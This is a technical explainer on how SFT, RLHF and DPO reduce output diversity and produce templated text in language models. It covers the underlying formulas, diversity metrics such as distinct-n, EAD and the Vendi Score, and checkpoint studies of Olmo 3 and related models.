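# How preference training makes language model outputs templated, and what negative examples change

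## How preference training works and what makes an output templated

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and draws one. In preference training, people, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model's probabilities toward the kind of answer they preferred. Much of the manner of chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude comes from this training.

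Readers usually prefer a model's answers after preference training, but the answers also tend to share the same openings, layouts and few ideas. Researchers use several terms to discuss this. A template is a word sequence, sentence pattern or answer structure that recurs across many outputs. Output diversity is how much outputs differ, and mode collapse is the concentration of a model's probability on a few outputs when many would be acceptable. Templates, low diversity and mode collapse don't always occur together, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

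### The usual order of training

Training starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. It tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has gone through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

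Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each answer token by token. The loss is the same as in the base stage, except that it counts only the answer tokens. After SFT, the model has learned the question-and-answer format. A frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference model, the baseline for comparison in the next stage.

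Preference training has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons between answers. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests.

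The proportions of data used at each stage have changed. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and a further 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected) and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The order of the stages also varies. DeepSeek's R1 went from SFT to reinforcement learning, then back to SFT on filtered samples, then to reinforcement learning again. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and use them to teach one final model on answers that the final model samples itself. A finding about preference training may therefore depend on the training that came before it.

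### From comparisons to a training objective

Write x for a prompt, y for a complete answer and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality score r(x, y) and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on their scores:

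P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal scores, each output has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

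A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Let y⁺ be the chosen answer in a pair and y⁻ the rejected one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The Bradley-Terry model uses a single scale of quality, but labellers do not all judge by the same one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between labellers of 68% and 72% in two influential projects. If 60% of votes go to one of two answers, the fitted gap in reward is about 0.4, whether every labeller was unsure or two groups firmly disagreed.

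With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that the model samples itself, and π₀ is the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In this case it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers the model now gives. It is zero when the two models agree entirely and grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model found unlikely. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving away: a small β lets training go further.

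*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it is meant to preserve variety. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on the tied answers if there are several. They stress that this would happen even if the reward model ranked every answer exactly as people would, because any probability on a second-best answer would still lower the expected reward.

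With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies an answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 1. The products are 0.6 and about 1.09, and after division A has 36% and B 64%. If the rewards were equal, the split would stay at 60–40. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

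Papers differ in whether a larger β means a stronger or weaker penalty. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so a large β there corresponds to a small β here.

DPO follows from the same formula by a change of variables. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

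−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

Each logarithm measures how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. At the first step the model is identical to its reference, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2, or about 0.69. Training uses no reward model and doesn't require the language model to generate anything. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) sort the variants by what they alter, such as the data, the form of the constraint, or a side effect like the drift toward longer answers.

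### Which outputs each stage raises and lowers

A positive update is a training step that raises the probability of a given output, and a negative update lowers it. The training stages differ in which of these updates they use.

| Stage | What training works on | What goes up | What goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | Each example answer | No answer in particular |
| RLHF | The model's own samples, with reward-model scores | Samples that beat a baseline score | Samples that fall short of it |
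| DPO | Preference pairs, often from an existing dataset | The chosen answer, relative to the rejected one | The rejected answer, relative to the chosen one |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | The model's own samples, with a pass or a fail | Samples that pass | Samples that fail |

SFT uses only positive examples. Probabilities add up to one, so making an example answer more likely must make other answers less likely, but the training data don't specify which ones. SFT can still narrow a model severely. Dierking and colleagues note that when each prompt has one target answer, the loss is lowest when that answer has probability one. The other three stages contain explicit negative signals. Lambert lists this as one of the main differences between RLHF and SFT, another being that RLHF evaluates a whole response at once while SFT works token by token.

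The source of the negative examples also matters. RLHF samples them from the model as it is being trained, which makes them on-policy. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling DPO pairs from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets, where the rejected answers may be ones the model would almost never write. Such examples are off-policy, and so are samples from an earlier version of the same model.

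Not all training uses a KL penalty, either. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers publish the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each training stage. The last stage, which rewards answers that pass a check, has no KL penalty. By Korbak and colleagues' argument, any model that always passes the check is optimal under such an objective. A model that solves a problem in a dozen ways scores the same as one that repeats a single solution, so the objective does not reward variety.

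### Four kinds of sameness

People who complain that a model "always sounds the same" may have any of four things in mind.

One kind of template is a recurring phrase. For example, a model might start its answers to questions about sourdough, mortgages and a sprained ankle with "It depends on a few things". The advice that follows is different each time and may be very good. A search for repeated word sequences finds such phrases immediately.

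A search for repeated wording can miss a repeated structure. A model asked to describe a kettle, a hotel and a bicycle might write "a quiet, sturdy kettle for the early riser", "a bright, airy hotel for the weekend guest" and "a light, nimble bicycle for the city commuter". These descriptions share only the words "a", "for" and "the", but they have the same structure. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) counted such structures by replacing each word with its part of speech and looking for sequences of four to eight tags that recur across a body of text. This method matches "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" with "a humorous insight into the perceived class".

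In summaries of film reviews, Shaib and colleagues found at least one common six-tag sequence in 95% of model outputs on average, compared with 38% of human-written texts. In summaries of medical evidence, the figures were 88% for models and 83% for people, because the genre itself is formulaic. A high rate of recurring structure is therefore hard to interpret without a human baseline for the same task. Preference training may not be the origin of these patterns. For the one model whose training data the team could search, about three quarters of the templates were already common in the pretraining text. This doesn't show whether later training made the model use them more often.

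A generic response would fit many different prompts equally well. Suppose a user writes that her brother wants a third loan, that she has to refuse, and that their parents must not find out. The model replies, "Be honest about how you feel, pick a calm moment and listen to his side." The same advice would fit resigning from a job or leaving a boyfriend. Even without repeated phrases, a single answer can be recognized as generic by how few of the prompt's details it uses.

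The last is low diversity among samples for one prompt. Suppose a model is asked twenty times to name a bakery in a disused railway station and proposes "Platform Crumb" eighteen times. The name is apt and no other prompt would produce it, so a user who asks once sees nothing wrong. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* opens with the best-known case, which is that ChatGPT seemed to have only a handful of jokes.

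Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Per-prompt diversity, which they call per-input diversity, is the variety among many samples for one prompt, averaged over prompts. Across-prompt diversity is the variety in a set that holds one sample from each of many prompts. They drew 16 samples for each of 500 prompts. Compared with SFT, RLHF substantially reduced per-prompt diversity, but it reduced across-prompt diversity on only some of their measures.

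Two hypothetical models show that diversity, whether per prompt or across prompts, doesn't determine how generic the answers are. A model that always gives the same carefully tailored answer to a given prompt has no per-prompt diversity and plenty across prompts, and none of its answers need be generic. A model that picks at random from a hundred stock replies, whatever the question, looks varied by both measures, but nearly everything it says is generic.

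Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3 on creative-writing prompts with its "Think" version, which was trained with SFT on step-by-step reasoning from two other models, then with DPO and reinforcement learning. Across 16 stories per prompt, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base version to 0.80 in the Think version, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think version was telling much the same story each time in different words, which a count of repeated phrases would have recorded as an improvement. Some of the rise in varied wording may be an artefact, because the team sampled both versions at a temperature of 0.6, while the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0 (temperature controls how far sampling strays from the likeliest tokens). That would not explain the fall in varied meaning, since a lower temperature should have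 made the base model's stories more alike as well.

### Why it matters

The loss of variety in writing affects readers and writers as a group, even when each user gets a better story. An automated judge preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but over the same prompts, the effective number of distinct stories in a batch of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who wrote or brainstormed with a chat model produced less varied material than they otherwise would have.

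Preference training may leave a model with only one view to offer on contested questions. Dierking and colleagues took everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, for instance one individualist and one collectivist, and trained models toward one side with SFT, RLHF or DPO. Under SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions after training on a small fraction of the data. With further training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, which makes it harder to defend the trained side as a default that users can override. They failed mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to the other side. A short round of training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. Because the training signal was deliberately one-sided, these results show what the methods can do, but not how often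 the problem occurs in commercial models.

Templated outputs do the most measurable harm to methods that draw many samples and choose among them. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model selects the best sample (Kirk and colleagues used 16), while majority voting takes the most common answer. Developers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. All of these depend on the attempts being different. If each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success, 16 independent attempts include at least one success 97% of the time, but 16 copies of one attempt succeed only 20% of the time.

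Losing variety does more harm on problems a model hasn't solved, because repeating a wrong answer doesn't help. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 samples from the finished Olmo 3 models amounted to about 1.3 distinct answers in meaning. The Think version gets 93% of those problems right at the first attempt, so repetition does little harm there. But *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, a model gave fewer different answers than before, even to questions it had never got right.

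## Measuring templates and variety at every checkpoint

Suppose 40% of a finished model's answers open in the same way. The habit may come from preference training, from SFT, or from the web text the base model learned to continue. Identifying the source requires taking the same measurements at each checkpoint, on the same prompts, because the finished model's outputs alone aren't enough to tell where the habit began. It also requires some human answers for comparison.

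### A procedure

Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks with a method that other developers can copy. All their diversity scores are per-prompt. Finding templates requires across-prompt scores and a human comparison set, so the steps below add them.

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, including open-ended tasks as well as ones with a right answer. Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts for most tasks. Check the prompts against the training data: in six of their 15 tasks, between 7% and 30% of the test text also occurred in the post-training data.
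2. Draw K samples per prompt from the base, SFT, preference-trained and final checkpoints. The Olmo 3 work used K = 16. Keep K the same throughout, because some of the scores depend on it.
3. Use identical decoding settings. Theirs were a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each draw to the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.
4. Strip everything except the answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning that some models write before answering. Base models also need a rule for where the answer ends.
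5. Compute each score both per prompt and across prompts.
6. Compute the across-prompt scores for human answers to the same prompts as well.
7. Record the length and quality of the answers next to their variety. A model that writes gibberish can score very well on variety.

Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, call variety among responses to the same prompt "multi-response diversity" and variety across prompts "test set diversity". Most scores for a set of texts can measure both. The per-prompt version scores the K samples for each prompt as a set, then averages over prompts. The across-prompt version scores the first sample from every prompt as one set, the second sample from every prompt as another, and so on, then averages the K results. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out that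 varied answers to each prompt don't guarantee varied answers over the whole test set.

One human answer per prompt is enough for the across-prompt comparison. A per-prompt human baseline requires several people to answer the same prompt.

Sixteen samples for one prompt share its peculiarities, so 500 prompts with 16 samples each are closer to 500 observations than to 8,000. The error estimate should therefore come from resampling whole prompts rather than single answers. A comparison of two checkpoints should take the difference on each prompt first and then average the differences.

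### Counting different words

The simplest score, distinct-n, looks at sequences of n tokens, known as n-grams:

distinct-n = N / C

Distinct-n is N/C, where N is the number of different n-grams in the text and C is the total number. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is about 0.83. All five word pairs are different, so distinct-2 is 1.

The score falls as texts get longer, because a writer soon uses up the common words and then has to repeat them. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found the same complaint in old research on children's language, where a child's score dropped the more the child said. Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), replaces C with the number of different tokens that chance would produce:

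EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different tokens in C random draws if all V tokens are equally likely.

To test EAD, Liu and colleagues compared its scores for ten dialogue systems with human ratings of their variety. Two of the systems tied on distinct-1, although one wrote longer replies (9.9 words on average, against 8.7). The system with longer replies scored higher on both EAD and the human ratings. Across all ten systems, the rank correlation with human ratings was higher for EAD than for distinct-1, at 0.62 against 0.42 on one dataset but only 0.65 against 0.62 on the other. Ten systems are too few to draw firm conclusions from either difference.

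EAD corrects for length much less on small sets than on large ones, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as independent of length. With the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens that Liu and colleagues used, a random text of 100,000 tokens would contain about 29,400 different tokens. EAD divides by 29,400 where distinct-1 divides by 100,000, so the correction is large. A random text of 2,000 tokens, roughly the size of 16 short answers to one prompt, would contain about 1,940 different tokens. EAD then divides by 1,940 instead of 2,000, and nearly all of the length bias remains. Even on larger sets, Liu and colleagues found that EAD fell with length on Twitter data, and they recommend plotting the score against text length before relying on it.

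Both scores also mix repetition within an answer with repetition between answers. The answers "yes yes yes yes" and "no no no no" contain two different words out of eight, so their distinct-1 is 0.25. Two copies of "the train leaves soon" contain four different words out of eight and score 0.5, although the answers are identical. A base model that gets stuck repeating itself can therefore score low even if its samples have nothing in common. This could explain some of the low score for varied wording that the base version of Olmo 3 received on stories.

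### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If e₁ to e_K are the embeddings of K samples, their mean pairwise distance is

D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

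where the sum covers each pair once. It is 0 for identical samples and 1 for unrelated ones.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a different measure from ecology, where researchers ask how many equally common species would be as diverse as the population they observe. To compute it, put the pairwise similarities into a table with K rows and K columns, with ones on the diagonal, and divide every entry by K. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K of this matrix are never negative and add up to one, so the entropy formula for probabilities applies to them:

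Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result runs from 1, when all the samples are identical, to K, when they are all unrelated.

Suppose three of four samples are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them. Of the six pairs, the three among the identical samples have a distance of 0 and the three that include the fourth have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 0.5. For the Vendi Score, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the two groups, 3/4 and 1/4. The entropy is −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25), or about 0.56, so the score is exp(0.56), or about 1.75. If the samples were split evenly between the two groups, the score would be 2.

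The two measures differ more on larger sets. In the table, samples within a group are identical and samples from different groups are unrelated.

| 16 samples | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| 15 identical, 1 unrelated | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| Two groups of 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four groups of 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Eight groups of 2 | 0.93 | 8 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 |

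Going from eight different answers to sixteen barely changes the mean distance but doubles the Vendi Score. Friedman and Dieng also object that averages of this kind ignore whether two features vary together. Suppose 16 stories use two heroes and two settings equally often, and a shared hero or a shared setting counts as half a match. The mean distance is 0.53 whether the stories use all four combinations or keep each hero in a single setting, but the Vendi Score is about 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second.

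The Vendi Score's "effective number" can be much lower than the number of different answers, because answers to one prompt share a subject and their embeddings are never unrelated. If each of 16 stories had a similarity of 0.8 to every other, the mean distance would be 0.2 and the Vendi Score about 2.7. The finished Olmo 3 models received nearly the same scores on story prompts. A score of 2.6 therefore doesn't mean that a model produced only two or three different stories, since 16 stories that all differed a little would score about the same. Karouzos and colleagues computed both measures from the same embeddings, and they caution that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

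Su, Wegmann and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026). They built series of five text sets in which one property increased from set to set: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether each measure put the five sets in the right order. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three properties. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi Score and 0.88 for the best performer, Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and scores its structure.

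Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, but each of their sets held 10,000 single sentences, much closer to an across-prompt collection than to 16 long answers to one prompt. For per-prompt measurements, it seems reasonable to keep the mean distance for comparison with older results and report the Vendi Score next to it.

How well mean pairwise distance works also depends on the embedding model. With one model, it ranked both the number of topics and their evenness poorly. With a second, it ranked both reasonably well, and with a third, it ranked evenness well but number poorly. A comparison of checkpoints should use one embedding model throughout, then repeat the scoring with another to see whether the ranking holds.

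Embeddings can also place opposite answers close together, because "lend him the money" and "don't lend him the money" are about the same thing. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Stasaski and Hearst ran an NLI classifier on every pair of responses in both directions, then added one point for each contradiction and subtracted one for each entailment. A set with two contradictions, three neutral results and one entailment scores 1.

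Karouzos and colleagues used the classifier's probabilities instead. For each pair of answers, they took P(entailment) − P(contradiction) in both directions and averaged the two to get a similarity sᵢⱼ. The diversity score is then

D_NLI = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ sᵢⱼ

It is near 0 when the answers all imply one another, near 1 when they are neutral, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh entailments.

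NLI classifiers learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compared two answers by pairing their first sentences, then their second sentences, and so on. One extra sentence at the start of an answer misaligns every later pair. The score is also hard to interpret for fiction, where a contradiction may be as slight as a different name for the hero. On contested questions, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradictory answers reflected a range of views or inconsistency.

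### Comparing patterns with human text

None of these scores identifies which phrases a model overuses. For that, count each pattern p in the model's text and in human text, and divide:

over-representation ratio of p = frequency in model text / frequency in human text

If a phrase opens 30% of a model's answers and 2% of the human ones, its ratio is 15. The ratio is unstable for rare patterns. A phrase that occurs 40 times in the model's text and twice in a human set of the same size has a ratio of 20, but one more human use would lower it to about 13. If the phrase never occurs in the human set, the ratio is undefined. It is best to require a minimum number of occurrences in the model's text and add a small constant to both counts before dividing. The patterns with the highest adjusted ratios are natural targets for negative examples.

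A pattern can be a phrase or one of the part-of-speech sequences that Shaib and colleagues call syntactic templates. They tagged a model's whole output using 36 parts of speech and kept the 100 most common sequences. In the film-review summaries, the rarest of the 100 occurred four times.

Three scores measure how templated the texts are. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Templates per token is the average number of templates per text divided by the average number of words per text. The compression ratio measures how much a standard file compressor shrinks a sequence of tags, since more repetitive sequences shrink more.

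The first two scores can lead to different conclusions. A six-tag template appeared in 97% of the film-review summaries by OLMo-7B Instruct, an earlier Allen Institute model, and in 46% of the human reference summaries, a ratio of 2.1. (The human figure of 38% given earlier averages these references with the reviews they summarise.) Per word, however, the model used 0.041 templates and the human writers 0.040, a ratio of almost exactly 1. The gap in template rate seems to come largely from length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template.

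Length does not explain every case. Llama-3-70B used 0.151 templates per word on the same task, almost four times the human figure. For summaries of medical evidence, though, only two of the nine models used more templates per word than the human authors.

Shaib and colleagues also varied how they sampled from OLMo-7B Instruct. In "open generation", they gave the model only the marker that begins a text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. The table shows the share of outputs with at least one six-tag template.

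| Sampling setting | Open generation | Film-review summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 97.0% |
| Default sampling | 75.5% | 96.6% |
| Temperature 0.8 to 0.95 | 71.8–75.4% | 96.6–97.4% |
| Top-p 0.8 to 0.95 | 71.0–77.2% | 95.8–97.8% |

Greedy decoding from a single fixed prompt produces the same text every time, so the 100% in the first row doesn't measure the model's general tendencies. In the other rows, the task mattered far more than the sampling setting. The results suggest that small adjustments to sampling won't remove templates from summaries, but the team tried only a narrow range of temperatures, so they don't rule out an effect at 0.3 or 1.2.

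To find where the templates came from, the team tagged a random 10 billion tokens of OLMo's pretraining data and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. The list contained three quarters of the model's templates, but only 34% of the other sequences from its outputs. The templates were also much more common in that data, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences. The model learned the templates early. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, text that matched the templates was already much easier for it to predict than other text.

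The comparison is somewhat biased towards this result, because a template is by definition a frequent sequence, and sequences that are frequent in one body of English are likely to be frequent in another. Templates taken from the human summaries would have made a stricter comparison. Counting templates at the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints of one model would show what later training adds, which is a separate question.

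### How the scores can mislead

A variety score can track sampling temperature closely and still be poor at detecting differences in meaning. Stasaski and Hearst report results on two test sets from earlier work, one of which contains model responses sampled at different temperatures to set their intended variety. On that set, the rank correlation with intended variety was 0.89 for distinct-n and 0.80 for a sentence-embedding measure.

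In the other set, people varied the wording of their responses and were told either to keep the meaning similar or to vary it too. One low-variety group, for example, includes "Sorry, but I don't agree" and "I think you are wrong about that". Across the whole set, distinct-n fell to 0.34, while the embedding measure reached 0.59 and the best NLI measure 0.62, close to the 0.63 of human judges. The difference between NLI and embeddings is within the margin of error, but both did far better than word counts. A rise in distinct-n or EAD after preference training is therefore weak evidence that a model's outputs vary more in meaning, as the Olmo 3 stories showed.

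Decoding settings such as temperature also affect the scores. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base version of Olmo 3 with the matched settings instead of its recommended ones, its score fell by 11% for embedding distance, 18% for EAD and 3% for NLI. These drops are small compared with the losses they found in training. Matched settings show how training changed the model's probabilities, while the recommended ones show what users will see. If the two rank the checkpoints differently, both belong in the results.

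Changes in length between checkpoints are harder to rule out. Karouzos and colleagues averaged over their models and found no consistent link across tasks between answer length and variety. For example, answers to GSM8K and to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are both about 140 words long, but their mean distances are 0.13 and 0.26. This comparison between tasks doesn't show what happens when a later checkpoint writes longer answers to the same prompts. A more direct check is to cut all the answers to a prompt to the same number of words and score them again.

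Finally, per-prompt scores can miss an opening that recurs across prompts. If a model rotates through 16 stock openings, the 16 samples for any one prompt will all begin differently and look as varied as possible, but a daily user will have seen every opening within a week or two. Across-prompt embedding scores help little, because answers about sourdough and mortgages are far apart however they begin. A simple way to find the repetition is to take one answer to each of 500 prompts and count how often each five-word opening appears. Each stock opening will appear about 31 times, and the same count on the human answers will show whether that is unusual.

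## Finding the training stage at which variety is lost

Some researchers who compared checkpoints found the largest loss of variety at preference training, while others found it at SFT. Their models, tasks and measures differ, but their findings conflict even for story writing by models from a single developer. Differences in training data may explain part of the disagreement.

### SFT against RLHF

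In 2023, Kirk and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons, using summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 posts with summaries to produce an SFT model. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used it to train the SFT model further with RLHF. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

RLHF reduced per-prompt diversity in both wording (EAD) and embedding distance, but made no meaningful difference to the NLI score. The same trends appeared across five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models.

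The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to pick from the SFT model's summaries, without changing the SFT model itself. If the reward model's preferences alone made summaries of different posts more alike, best-of-16 should have lost variety too, but its summaries were at least as varied as plain SFT's in wording and embedding distance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model can't fully explain the loss. The test isn't decisive, because picking the best of 16 is a mild form of selection, and RLHF can move much further toward answers the reward model scores highly.

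They also tried a stronger KL penalty. Quality fell, as they expected, but per-prompt diversity fell as well. This conflicts with the formula for the optimum, in which a larger penalty (β) keeps the model closer to its reference. One possible reason is that a real training run doesn't reach the optimum.

Two gaps limit what the comparison can show about training stages. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, worked poorly on long answers. Their main diversity results also leave out the base model, so they can't show how much variety, if any, SFT had already removed.

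EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, set out to measure variety at every stage of training in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (listed on the group's own site as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*). The study distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A model can spread its probability over many next words and still tell the same story each time if those words are synonyms, so measuring only the spread of next-token probabilities could lead researchers to the wrong stage.

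### DPO in stories, SFT in reasoning

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) included the base model and found the steepest drop in variety at DPO. They took 53 prompts from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write, and kept 50 human stories for each. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt, up to 500 tokens long. Base models often produce something other than a story, so every sample began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story.

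In all five model families they tested, the finished model's stories varied less than the base model's on every per-prompt measure. For two of the families, OLMo and OLMo 2, the predecessors of Olmo 3, they could also test the checkpoints in between. Per-prompt diversity declined at each step. The case against DPO comes mainly from a different set of measures, which pool the stories for all the prompts and compare them with the pooled human stories:

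- Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space that the model's stories cover.
- Precision is the share of the model's stories that fall within the region that the human stories cover.
- MAUVE is a single score for how closely the two collections match.

Recall and MAUVE fell far more at DPO than at SFT. Reinforcement learning on checked answers, the last stage, had little effect.

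Recall can fall even when a model's stories stay as varied as before, for example if the model switches from the style of Reddit amateurs to that of magazine fiction. Such a switch should also lower precision, but the finished models had higher precision than the base models. This suggests that their stories occupied a smaller part of the same region. MAUVE can't distinguish a loss of variety from a loss of quality, because it falls with either. The borrowed openings added some variety to every model's stories, so the real narrowing may be larger than these scores indicate.

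Part of the gap came from the prompt format. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the finished models the same task both as plain text to continue and as a request in the chat format used in training. The chat format reduced variety further on almost every measure. Base models have no chat format, so if a comparison introduces it at the SFT checkpoint, its effect will be mistaken for an effect of SFT.

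On reasoning problems, the loss of variety can begin before preference training. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@1 improved during SFT while pass@k fell rapidly. Neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored pass@k. The paper's explanation is that SFT concentrates the model's probability on one line of reasoning and one final answer.

### Two versions of Olmo 3

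The Olmo 3 experiments by Karouzos and colleagues show how much pipelines with the same stages can differ in where they lose variety. All 13 checkpoints have 7 billion parameters and descend from one base model. Six, known as RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Six more belong to the Think and Instruct lines, which both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning but used different data.

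| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starts from | Base model | Think model after SFT |
| SFT data | 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 |
| DPO data | About 200,000 pairs | About 260,000 pairs, including longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model |
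| Reinforcement learning | Checked answers, no KL penalty | Same method |

The next table shows variety in meaning, measured as the mean pairwise distance among 16 answers to a prompt. Each figure is a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over 15 tasks. The RL-Zero row is the average of the six RL-Zero models.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
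| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened at SFT. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 points, or about 37% of the variety left after SFT, compared with about 11% in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after a narrow SFT stage, the chosen and rejected answers both resemble what the model already writes, so DPO has little to change.

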